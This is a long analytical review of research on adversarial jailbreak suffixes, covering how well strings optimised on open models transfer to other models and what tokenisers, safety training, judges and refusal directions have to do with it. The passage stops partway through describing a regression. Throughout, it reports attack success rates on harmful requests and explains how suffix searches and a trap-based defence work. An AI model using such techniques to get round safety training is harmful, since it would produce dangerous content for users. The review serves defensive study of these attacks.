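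Their explanation is that text is the real input to these models. Each model has its own adapter for turning images into embeddings, so changing an image is more like changing an internal representation. The experiment shows that adversarial text can transfer where adversarial images had failed. It is less informative about the role of tokenisers, because models built on the same language model share both a vocabulary and most of their learned behaviour, and either could explain the stronger transfer within a family.

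### When two models do not receive the same units

The mathematical model assumes that both networks receive the same x, which for language models could mean the text or the tokens. If x means the tokens, the assumption fails whenever the two tokenisers split the string differently. If x means the text, the argument still holds, because tokenisation can count as the first step in computing φ(x). The proof needs only equal outputs for equal text, however they are computed.

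Different tokenisers therefore do not contradict the theory, but they make it harder for two models to compute the same function. Models with very different units can still behave alike, at least on the kind of text used for training. Some evidence for this comes from distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes a method that compares the probabilities two models give to matching stretches of text. It works even if the original model uses sub-words and the imitator uses single bytes, and it produced a competitive byte-level model.

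Agreement between two models' predictions is hard to check in detail when their vocabularies differ, because the usual measure compares probabilities token by token. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reviews the alternatives, each of which discards some information. One method sorts each model's probabilities and compares them by rank, ignoring which tokens they belong to. Another includes a comparison that covers only the tokens in both vocabularies. Comparing whole stretches of text gives one number per stretch and doesn't show how the models differ within it.

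There is also direct evidence that a model's vocabulary affects what it learns. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates how the probability of a word such as "hello" would change if the vocabulary had no single token for it. Without that token, models with 850 million parameters would give the word's characters roughly 2.7 times less probability. The effect appeared across several vocabulary sizes, model sizes and tokenisers. Two models with the same training text but different vocabularies would therefore assign different probabilities to many words, although a difference of this size need not change whether a chat model refuses a request.

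I expect the theory to be least reliable for nonsense strings. Two models trained on similar text should respond similarly to ordinary sentences, because both learn to predict them. Training does much less to make them respond similarly to a string that resembles nothing in their training text, and their tokenisers are also more likely to split such a string in different places. Yet Zou and colleagues report transfer even to models that represent the same text with completely different tokens, so models must sometimes respond similarly even to nonsense strings.

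The experiment on vision-language models cannot show how often this happens, because the paper does not report how much of each suffix's tokenisation stayed the same on each target. A cleaner test would use models with the same training text and safety training but different tokenisers. If strings transferred much less between those models than between copies that also shared a tokeniser, the difference in vocabulary would be the likely cause.

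## How well a model reads text cut in an unfamiliar way

When an adversarial string works on one model and fails on another, the models differ in their weights and usually also in how they split the string into tokens, so researchers can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. They can isolate the effect of the split by giving one model the same text divided into tokens in different ways. Any change in its answers then comes from the split.

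A non-canonical tokenisation is any split of a text other than the canonical one, such as lo + w + est_ for "lowest" with the vocabulary from corpus A. Researchers can give any open model such a split by feeding it token IDs directly. Models train almost entirely on canonical splits, so one might reasonably expect them to read other splits badly.

### English text in unfamiliar tokens

Models read text cut in an unfamiliar way surprisingly well, at least in English. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 standard tests to three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer requests as well as to continue text. They ran each test with random splits, which divide the canonical tokens further, and with splits into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, on average.

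| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The paper's abstract gives only the top row of results, qualified by "up to". OLMo lost over a quarter of its score when the text was split at random and more than a third when it was split into single characters. The models that scored highest on normal text also kept the largest share of their scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models cope better in general, though three models are limited evidence for this.

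The percentages of their scores that models keep also look better than they should on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, random splits reduced Llama's score from 86.2% to 67.0%, so it kept 78% of its score. But random guessing would score 50%, and Llama's lead over guessing shrank from 36 points to 17. Qwen scored only 46.0% on Winogrande, which has two options per question, even with its usual tokens, so the percentage it kept there means very little.

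Tests without answer options, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, are more convincing because a model is very unlikely to guess the right number. Qwen solved 87.3% of the problems with canonical tokens, 81.2% with random splits and 78.8% with single characters, so it must have understood most of them even when the text was cut in an unfamiliar way.

Zheng and colleagues made the tokeniser skip some of its merges at random, which gave splits of many different lengths. In general, the more tokens a split produced, the worse the models did. This matters for transfer when the target model splits a string much more finely than the source model did.

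The random splits in these experiments never move an existing boundary. They can turn low + est_ into lo + w + est_, but they cannot turn n + est_ into ne + s + t + _, because that removes the boundary after the n. A different tokeniser often does move boundaries, so the experiments cover only part of what happens when a string is transferred between models.

A model can also do better when text is split differently from how it was in training. Llama 3.1's tokeniser divides 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as 8, 492, 079 and 913. This raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no further training. Splitting text into single characters also raised its accuracy at choosing the right description for a piece of code, from 68.6% to 82.9%.

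### Why base models do worse

A base model has only learned to continue text. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 requests cut into single characters, the answers were mostly garbled. At most 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common English words. One model, asked for a recipe, began with "I aam glade tio hear".

Two smaller tests on Llama 3.1 suggest that this is not a failure to understand the request, although it looks like one. In the first, the model had to repeat a word while correcting any typing errors. When the word was given in single characters, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the second, the model had to pick the misspelt word from a pair in which the misspelt word was in canonical tokens and the correctly spelt one was in single characters. The base model was right 48.2% of the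 time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both the base model and the instruction-tuned model can usually identify the intended word, but neither can reliably distinguish an unusual split from a spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues argue that this explains the garbled answers. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds spelling mistakes of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however messy the request is.

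They tested the explanation by training a small Llama base model on requests and answers, changing one feature at a time. After ordinary training, 79% of the words in its answers were on the list of common words. When they removed the text that separates a request from its answer, the figure fell to 7%. Plain labels ("Question:" and "Answer:") worked as well as the special markers of a chat format. When they instead put the markers around two halves of an ordinary passage, the figure was only 18%, so the model also needed real requests to learn from.

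This result fits the explanation well, though it comes from one small model. It also means that results for base models may not predict well how chat models behave, and chat models are the ones that refuse requests.

### Other languages

English is probably an easy case, because most tokenisers learned their vocabularies from samples containing a lot of English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Poulami Ghosh and Preethi Jyothi tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. Two tasks require short answers (reading comprehension and school maths), and four are multiple-choice. They drew random splits from all the possible ones, so a split could move token boundaries as well as add new ones, and they re-split the whole question, including the answer options.

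| Model | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 9.9% | 20.9% |

These are losses relative to each model's normal score, averaged over languages and tasks. Qwen lost the least with single characters, but Gemma lost slightly less than Qwen with random splits. Ghosh and Jyothi call Qwen the most robust of the three.

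The same Llama model lost 12.3% with random splits in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, about half its loss in Ghosh and Jyothi's paper. Differences in the tests and in how the splits were drawn may explain some of the gap. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their score on short-answer tests, perhaps because a model writes its answer in canonical tokens and can then rely on that text as it continues. But Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses on short answers with random splits. Guessing may be part of the reason, since it limits how far multiple-choice scores can fall.

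Longer input could explain some of the loss. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one multiple-choice test, Multi-ARC, using only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points with splits up to 5% longer than the canonical one, compared with 6.5 points for unrestricted random splits. Since this removed more than half of the loss, their conclusion that the gap "largely persists" seems too strong. The model is presumably Qwen 3, because the average canonical score in this check is exactly the one they give for Qwen 3 elsewhere.

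Even that check doesn't show how much of the loss came from length, because a split with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one probably shares many of its boundaries. It does clearly show a difference between languages. English accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.9%, while Hungarian fell from 78.9% to 71.1% and Arabic from 78.3% to 73.0%.

Ghosh and Jyothi connect these differences to how finely a tokeniser already divides a language. They fitted a statistical model to the individual questions in Multi-ARC, controlling for whether the language model had answered each one correctly with canonical tokens. In English, each additional canonical token per word was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a correct answer under a non-canonical split. In Italian and Basque, the odds were about 13% lower. The odds fell in all the languages they list, but the size of the fall varies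 too much for a general rule.

The main comparison leaves out nine languages, most of them South Asian, because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them nearly into single characters. It allows about 10^3.5 ways to split an average Bengali test sentence, while Gemma's allows about 10^64. On Multi-ARC, random splits reduced Qwen's accuracy in Bengali from 57.7% to 52.6% and Gemma's from 65.6% to 53.8%. Qwen's smaller loss is not good evidence that it reads unfamiliar splits of Bengali better, because random splitting could change so little of its usual split.

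Larger models lost somewhat less. Between the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, the loss from random splits fell from 14.6% to 10.8% in reading comprehension and from 21.1% to 16.2% in maths. Training can also help. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that models trained only on canonical splits were brittle and that models fine-tuned on random splits were much less so.

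In a final experiment, Ghosh and Jyothi took the list of numbers that a model computes at the last token of a sentence and searched for the closest match among those for sentences in another language. For all three models, this search found the sentence's translation most often with canonical tokens. An unfamiliar split therefore changes a model's internal representation of a sentence, even if the model might still answer a question about it correctly.

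### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenisers

Unlike the models in these experiments, a target model in a transfer test receives its own tokeniser's canonical split, which is the kind it trained on. For ordinary text, the experiments with one model are therefore harsher than transfer. To measure how the choice of tokeniser affects a model in normal use, researchers need several models that differ only in their tokeniser.

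Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 such models, one for each tokeniser they compared. The models have the same design and about a billion parameters each, not counting embeddings. Training normally starts from random numbers, which would have made the models differ by chance, so the researchers combined all 14 vocabularies into one list and drew one set of starting embeddings for it. If "low" was a token in five of the vocabularies, it began with the same embedding in all five models. The other starting weights and the order of the training documents were also the same.

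Each model trained on the same number of tokens, which amounted to nearly five times as much text for some models as for others. To check whether this difference mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text and found the same pattern of results.

The test has 4,941 items, built from easy multiple-choice questions such as completing "The capital of France is" with Paris, London, Berlin or Rome. There are 40 of these questions in each of five languages (English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi), plus smaller sets on maths and science. Native speakers then altered each question in ways that occur in real use, such as adding typing errors, writing Chinese in Latin letters, or typing Turkish on an English keyboard. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability after adjusting for length in bytes, so a tokeniser that needs more tokens for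 an option is not at a disadvantage.

The measure is the relative loss of accuracy:

loss = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A fall from 80% to 60% is thus a loss of 25%. The table gives the average loss across the 14 models, along with the smallest and largest loss for a single model.

| Alteration | Language | Average loss | Smallest | Largest |
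|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another keyboard or script | Not English | 31% | 23% | 36% |
| Optional accents and vowel marks | Not English | 44% | 33% | 55% |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | English | 11% | 4% | 18% |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | Not English | 8% | 1% | 15% |
| Word endings, compounds and contractions | English | 24% | 18% | 31% |
| Word endings, compounds and contractions | Not English | 4% | −7% | 11% |
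| Typing errors, scanning errors and look-alike characters | English | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Typing errors, scanning errors and spacing | Not English | 21% | 18% | 25% |
| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | English | 22% | 14% | 29% |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | English | 28% | 10% | 43% |
| Decorative Unicode characters | English | 53% | 11% | 61% |
| Average of all rows | | 24% | 17% | 27% |

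The negative figure belongs to TokenMonster, whose model did slightly better on the altered questions than on the originals.

The kind of alteration matters far more than the tokeniser. Average losses in the table range from 4% to 53% across the kinds of alteration, while the overall averages of the 14 models range from 17% to 27%, or from 22% to 27% without TokenMonster.

Some of the losses seem to come from how tokenisers divide damaged words. GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single token for "doctor" but splits the typo "doctro" into doct + ro. Misplacing the space in the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("number of days") gives *güns ayısı*, which Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits into gü + ns + ay + ısı, leaving neither original word whole. The byte-based model, ByT5, has no whole-word tokens for an error to break up, and it had the smallest loss on English spelling and grammar mistakes, at 4%.

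Other losses have little to do with splits. When "week" became "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the 14 models got it wrong. Both words are single tokens, so those models were reacting to the change of word. The main difference from the experiments with one model is that the text changes along with the tokens, so only a comparison between the 14 models can suggest how much the tokens contributed.

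Small changes in how a formula is written can stop a model from recognising it. All the models recognised `m^3` as a unit of volume in plain text. Eight still did when it was surrounded by dollar signs, as LaTeX requires (`$m^3$`), and only two did when the 3 was also in curly brackets (`$m^{3}$`). All three versions mean the same thing and use only ordinary keyboard characters.

### Which part of a tokeniser helps

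TokenMonster's result is the most surprising, because its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and was built from English text alone. TokenMonster treats a word the same way with or without a space before it, so its model has fewer forms of each word to learn. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency helps.

But TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, at 76% against an average of 84%. Taking 17% off 76% leaves 63%, and taking 24% off 84% leaves 64%. This calculation is rough because the averages weight the questions differently. Still, it suggests that TokenMonster's model answered about as many altered questions correctly as the others did, and that much of the reason for its smaller drop is that it started from a lower accuracy.

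XGLM's tokeniser had by far the smallest loss on decorative characters, 11% against an average of 53%. Its Unicode normalisation turns most of those characters back into plain letters before the text is split. On the other ten rows of the table its average loss is 23%, slightly worse than the overall 21%. Its good result on decorative characters therefore comes from normalisation and is almost no evidence about the quality of its vocabulary.

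The two cases illustrate the main limit of the comparison, which Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge. They used existing tokenisers, which differ in algorithm, vocabulary size, training text and rules all at once. To isolate the effect of vocabulary size, for instance, researchers would need tokenisers that differ only in size. Within this set, neither vocabulary size nor the average number of tokens per word explained which models coped best.

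Altıntaş and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call tokeniser design the dominant influence on robustness. When they trained models with Llama 3.2's tokeniser, the average loss was 26% at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion. That four-point improvement is nearly as large as the whole spread among the 13 tokenisers other than TokenMonster. They also tested much larger commercial-scale models, trained for far longer, and found modest improvements. Size and training probably matter less than one might hope, but these results do not clearly show that the tokeniser matters more.

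The 14 models are also base models answering multiple-choice questions. They have had no safety training, so an adversarial string has no refusal to overcome.

### From ordinary text to optimised nonsense

Instruction-tuned models can usually understand an English sentence even when it is split into tokens they have rarely seen together. Reading is easier for a target model, which receives the text in its own canonical split. If a request rewritten in persuasive English works on one model but not another, the difference in tokenisers is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

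A model may not recover nonsense strings as well as it recovers words. When it receives "lowest" in single characters, it seems to treat the input as a misspelling of a word it knows. An adversarial suffix often has no correct form to recover, and its effect may depend on the exact tokens that the search selected. Zheng and colleagues' test of recovery used 500 common English words, so it doesn't show whether models can recover strings that are not words.

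A benchmark measures whether a model still understands a question, but an adversarial suffix has to keep the model from refusing. A model could understand a request equally well under two splits of the same text and still refuse only one. Safety training may also cover unusual splits less well than ordinary ones.

A suffix won't necessarily fail when its tokens change. Some suffixes contain whole words or recognisable pieces of code, which could remain readable when split differently, as ordinary text does. Fragments of less common languages and unusual symbols are probably most at risk, judging by the larger losses for Hungarian, Arabic and decorative characters. This is a guess, because those losses were measured on questions about general knowledge and science, not on suffixes.

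A direct test would be to split a suffix that works on a model into different tokens, keeping the text and the model the same. If the attack success rate fell sharply while the model's answers to ordinary questions stayed about as good, the suffix must have depended on its exact tokens. If the rate hardly changed, the suffix's failure on another model would need a different explanation.

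## Which strings have transferred between which models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported success against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with adversarial strings made on small open models. The paper's title uses "universal" for strings that work on many different requests and "transferable" for strings that work on other models. Many readers merged the two into the stronger claim that one string can work on almost any language model.

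### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues searched for two strings using Vicuna and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco together. Both are open chat models. They tested the strings on 388 harmful requests that the searches had not used. The table shows the share of requests to which each commercial model gave a harmful answer. The last column counts a request as a success if any of the three strings, or a longer fourth one, worked.

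| Target | No string | The string made on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the last column. They are relevant to an attacker who can try several strings, but they overstate how well any one string transfers, because adding strings can only raise them. They are also inconsistent. For GPT-4, the results table gives 46.9% and the text gives 53.6%, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together.

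PaLM 2's figures also overstate how often a single answer was harmful, because Zou and colleagues collected eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If the eight answers were independent and all requests were equally hard, a 36.1% success rate would mean that only about 5% of answers were harmful, since 1 − (1 − 0.054)⁸ is about 0.36.

Even after these corrections, the string made on Vicuna and Guanaco clearly transferred to GPT-3.5, whose vocabulary is very different from theirs. It raised the rate there from 2% to 47%.

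The same column also has results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share a tokeniser. Both models therefore received the string as identical tokens, apart from any difference in the chat markers around it. It worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 but 29% of requests to GPT-4. The gap was wider between Claude 1, at 38%, and Claude 2, at 2%. If Simon Willison is right that no Claude model changed its tokeniser before Opus 4.7, those two also received identical tokens.

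Zou and colleagues report success rates close to 100% on several open models that they had not used in the search, and a markedly lower rate on ChatGLM-6B. The near-perfect result on Pythia-12B is weak evidence of transfer, because a plain instruction about how to begin the answer worked just as well on that model. Zou and colleagues suggest that the strings did better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from ChatGPT. If so, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 share a way of answering, which Vicuna could learn without the two models having any token IDs in common.

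### Thirteen open models in 2024

Meade and colleagues tested the stronger claim on 13 open models in a 2024 preprint, which the journal TACL published in 2025. They made three strings on each of 21 groups of source models, 63 in all, and measured the change in attack success rate for each string.

Meade and colleagues first checked that they could reproduce the earlier work, using the original phrase-matching judge and the same 388 requests. Their strings did about as well as those of Zou and colleagues on all four open models they compared, so the disagreement is mainly about how far the 2023 results generalise. Zou and colleagues had targeted only one open model with thorough safety training, Llama 2, and Meade and colleagues added several more.

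To test transfer, they made new strings on three groups of source models from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. Strings from two of the three groups had some success on MosaicML's MPT-7B-Chat. Strings made only on Vicuna also had some success on Guanaco-7B. The average change was exactly zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the two Starling models.

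Meade and colleagues count negative changes as zero, so an average of exactly zero cannot be the result of positive and negative changes cancelling out. These three models also gave no harmful answers to the test requests without a string. Each model therefore answered 225 times (three groups, three strings per group and 25 requests) without giving an answer that the judge labelled harmful. The searches had used the same 25 requests, which should have made success easier.

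But nine strings are a small sample of the strings a search might find. If one string in five worked on Llama 2, nine independent strings would all fail about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If half of them worked, all nine would fail only 0.2% of the time. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against frequent transfer to these models than against occasional transfer, and Meade and colleagues say they do not claim that no strings transfer to them.

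Their definition of consistent transfer is also demanding, because a string has to work on a majority of the other models. A string that worked on five out of twelve would count as inconsistent. That standard is fair for a claim of universal transfer, but such a string is already a serious problem for a company that wants to know whether its own model is at risk.

### Same and different tokenisers

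The clearest cases from the study fill all four cells of a table that sorts pairs of models by whether they share a tokeniser.

| | Some transfer | No transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokeniser | Vicuna to Guanaco-7B | Vicuna to Llama 2 7B; Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B |
| Different tokenisers | Vicuna to MPT-7B-Chat | Vicuna to Gemma-7B |

Vicuna and Guanaco share a tokeniser, which the joint searches on them required. The versions of Vicuna in the 2024 study are fine-tuned from Llama 2 and keep its vocabulary. Gemma's tokeniser differs from Llama 2's. MPT-7B-Chat almost certainly uses EleutherAI's tokeniser, like MPT-7B-8k from the same series. Zou and colleagues also describe their targets, which include an MPT model, as having distinct vocabularies.

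The top right and bottom left cells confirm that a shared tokeniser is neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer. It could still make transfer more likely, but one or two examples per cell are too few to show whether it does.

The two examples in the top right cell are not equally good. Llama 2 is so resistant that strings often fail on the model they were made on, and when that happens, their failure on another model is hardly a failure to transfer. Strings made on the 13-billion-parameter version raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of the three strings made on both sizes together produced no harmful answers from either.

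The case of Vicuna and Llama 2 7B avoids this problem, because searches on Vicuna usually succeed. In tests by Zou and colleagues, a string made on Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of new requests to the same model. The two models share a tokeniser, and both started from the weights of Llama 2's base model. Strings made on Vicuna nevertheless failed on Llama 2's chat version, while they had some success on MPT, which has different weights and a different vocabulary.

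Every target in the right-hand column of the table went through preference optimisation, a kind of safety training that teaches a model to favour some answers over others, but neither target in the left-hand column did. In this small set of pairs, the kind of safety training predicts transfer perfectly, while the tokeniser does not predict it at all.

### One base model, two kinds of safety training

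A better comparison keeps the tokeniser fixed and changes only the target's training. Meade and colleagues made this possible with Saferpaca-7B, which they created by fine-tuning the Llama 2 base model on example answers, including 2,000 about safety. They used the same chat format and opening instructions as for Meta's Llama 2 chat model, so both models receive any given string as the same tokens, with the same tokens on either side.

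Without an adversarial string, Saferpaca gave harmful answers to only 4% of the test requests, and the Llama 2 chat model gave none. But strings made on other models often transferred to Saferpaca and almost never to the Llama 2 chat model. Tokenisation can't explain this difference, because both models tokenise text in the same way.

This comparison shows how much the result can vary when the tokens stay the same. The study can't isolate the effect of changing the tokens, because no two of its models differ only in their tokeniser.

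### An adapter trained as a defence

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also compares models that share a tokeniser. It proposes a defence that adds an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, to an existing model, and tests it on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B. The adapter does not change the vocabulary, so the base and adapted models split every string in the same way.

The adapter is meant to make a search for adversarial strings more likely to get stuck on strings that don't work. It is also meant to draw the search towards 100 marker tokens that are rare in ordinary text, so that the defender can recognise a string that does succeed.

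Strings made on the base models, using a search method designed to produce transferable strings, worked on 89% of requests to Qwen, 38% to Llama 3 and 81% to Vicuna. Du and colleagues report that the success rate fell to zero in all three families when they gave strings made on a base model to its adapted version. The adapted models otherwise performed similarly, scoring only 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

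Here too, the strings did not transfer even though the models share a tokeniser, but Du and colleagues had trained the adapter to make such strings fail. Ordinary fine-tuning might have much less effect. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, for example, soft prompts transferred consistently among the fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model.

Du and colleagues also use an unusual measure of success. They count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful and the string contains too few marker tokens to be recognised. They report a success rate of zero for transferable strings made directly on the adapted models. About 30% of those attacks (91 of 300, with 100 requests to each of three models) obtained harmful answers, but none counted because all 91 strings contained marker tokens.

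This weakens the paper's claim that strings made on an adapted model fail even on that model. It is less of a problem for strings made on the base models, because the adapter did not influence those searches and Du and colleagues list the strings as untraceable. The zero for base-model strings is therefore probably a real failure to transfer.

The abstract also misstates the average attack success rate as below 0.01%. The results table gives it as 0.01, a fraction equal to 1%. Including the attacks that the defender could recognise, the adapted models gave harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or 8%. The average without a defence was 53%, so the adapter still helps a great deal.

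Tokenisation affects how well a defender can recognise adversarial strings. Du and colleagues found fewer marker tokens in strings made on Vicuna and attribute this mainly to Vicuna's tokeniser, which splits the chosen markers differently from the other two. A method that counts particular tokens needs a separate design for each vocabulary, even if the strings work across several.

### Why the pairs are hard to compare

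Models with the same tokeniser often come from the same model family. Vicuna and Guanaco are both derived from Meta's Llama models, so the transfer between them could come from their shared weights, their shared vocabulary or both. The same is true of the larger and smaller Vicuna models, where Zou and colleagues found that strings nearly always transferred from one to the other. The experiment with vision-language models doesn't separate these explanations either.

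Models with different tokenisers can still be related through their training data, as Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are. Comparing the number of transfers with and without a shared tokeniser would therefore underestimate the tokeniser's effect, because some pairs with different tokenisers can behave alike for other reasons.

Targets also differ in how easily any string can affect them. In the 2024 study, the models that the strings could influence were already less cautious. Without a string, Guanaco-7B gave harmful answers to 16% of the test requests and MPT-7B-Chat to 12%, while Llama 2 and Gemma-7B gave none. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) relates transfer to a model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests.

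Companies may also have patched their models between tests, since Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication. Meade and colleagues later saw little transfer to GPT-4, where the earlier paper had reported a 29% success rate for one string.

In 2023, one string made on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. In Du and colleagues' later tests, strings made on Vicuna-13B worked on 2%. The tokeniser can hardly explain the drop, since Vicuna and GPT-3.5 had different vocabularies in both tests. OpenAI may have made the model more resistant, but the drop could also be due to the different strings, requests and judge used in the later test.

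Judges can differ greatly. The phrase search that Zou and colleagues used counts any answer, even nonsense, as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. The version that Meade and colleagues reproduced includes "Hello!" in the list, so a harmful answer that began with that word would count as a refusal.

In one sample answer from the 2024 study, a Starling model was asked how to steal from a shop, agreed to help, and then began a guide to avoiding theft. The string had stopped the refusal but had not produced the requested instructions. Llama-Guard might label such an answer harmless, while a phrase search might count it as a success. Meade and colleagues also cut answers off after 64 tokens and did not check whether they were relevant or useful. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer and counted scores above 5 as successes.

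The judge also matters in the best-known case of transfer. Meade and colleagues say they reproduced the success on GPT-3.5, but the results they cite come from the phrase search, so they mainly confirm that the model stopped using refusal phrases.

### How strongly a shared tokeniser predicts success

Du and colleagues also tried strings from their three base models on seven other models, which allows a rough estimate of the link between tokenisers and transfer. The search method, the judge and the type of request are the same throughout. Two of the 21 pairs share a tokeniser. Vicuna-13B uses Llama 2's tokeniser, and Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 have the same vocabulary apart from special tokens.

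| Target | Strings from Qwen 2.5 7B | Strings from Llama 3 8B | Strings from Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 10% | 10% (same tokeniser) |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 14B | 3% (same tokeniser) | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Strings did not transfer well within the two pairs of models that share a tokeniser. Strings from Vicuna worked on Llama 2 exactly as often as strings from Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's. On Qwen 2, strings from its close relative Qwen 2.5 worked on 3% of requests, compared with 16% for strings from Llama 3.

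Among the four open targets, the two pairs with a shared tokeniser average 6.5% and the other ten average 17.4%. The correlation between sharing a tokeniser and transfer is about −0.26, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Most of the difference comes from Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, on which strings from every source did well. Without Yi, the averages are 6.5% and 7.7%, and the correlation is −0.12.

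Only two pairs share a tokeniser, so these coefficients are far too uncertain to show that sharing one is a disadvantage, but they make a strong positive link look unlikely for this attack. The comparison also omits the targets' rates without a string, so some of the rates may have little to do with the strings. Yi, for example, might have answered many of the requests anyway.

Whether two models share a tokeniser is also a crude measure. Adversarial strings keep most of their tokens across vocabularies on average, so a target with a different tokeniser may still receive many of the tokens the search produced. Measuring token consistency separately for each string and target would show whether strings that keep more of their tokens succeed more often.

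Even then, the result would be a correlation. Strings made of common words probably keep more of their tokens across vocabularies, and they may also transfer better because different models have learned similar responses to those words. A comparison of many strings could therefore find that token consistency predicts transfer even if changes in tokens did not reduce it.

Differences in vocabulary can explain at most part of the results for GPT-3.5. The vocabularies of Llama 3 and Qwen contain almost all of GPT-3.5's tokens, and strings from both worked on it more often than strings from Vicuna did. But strings from Llama 3 worked almost three times as often as strings from Qwen, even though the two vocabularies cover GPT-3.5's about equally well.

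The results for Gemini fit the explanation even less well. Gemini Pro's vocabulary contains a larger share of Llama 2's tokens than of Llama 3's or Qwen's. If Gemini 2.0 Flash has a similar vocabulary, it was most likely to contain the tokens in Vicuna's strings. But those strings worked on 1% of requests, while strings from the other two models worked on 20% and 22%.

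## Causes of transfer other than the tokeniser

Some strings fail on a target model even when it receives exactly the tokens that the search selected, so the cause must lie in the models or the string. Researchers have tried to explain these failures by how strongly the string weakens the target's tendency to refuse, how similar the two models are internally, how developers trained them, and how closely the search fitted the string to the source model.

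### The refusal direction

In a study published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, Ball and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial strings on each of four chat models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B. Each set had 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests. A larger Llama 3 model judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

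Their explanation starts from a model's activations, the numbers it computes inside a layer as it reads a text. They take the activations at the last token of each request and average them separately for harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction is the difference:

v = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

They cite earlier evidence that adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse even harmless requests. Three quantities follow from a, the list of activations for a request alone, and b, the list for the same request with a suffix.

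- Alignment of the request with refusal: s = a·v
- Push away from refusal by the suffix: Δ = a·v − b·v
- Sideways shift: δ = ‖(b − p(b)) − (a − p(a))‖, where p(x) = (x·v / ‖v‖²)v is the part of x that lies along v

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If activations average (6, 2) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones, the difference is v = (4, 0), so only the first number counts towards refusal.

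| | Activations | Alignment | Push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (5, 3) | 20 | | |
| With suffix 1 | (2, 7) | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| With suffix 2 | (5, 9) | 20 | 0 | 6 |

Suffix 1 lowers the activations' alignment with refusal to 8, the same as for an average harmless request. Suffix 2 changes the activations more in total but leaves their alignment with refusal unchanged.

### What predicts success within one model

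Ball and colleagues tried each string on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gives 990,000 pairs of string and request per model. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a harmful answer:

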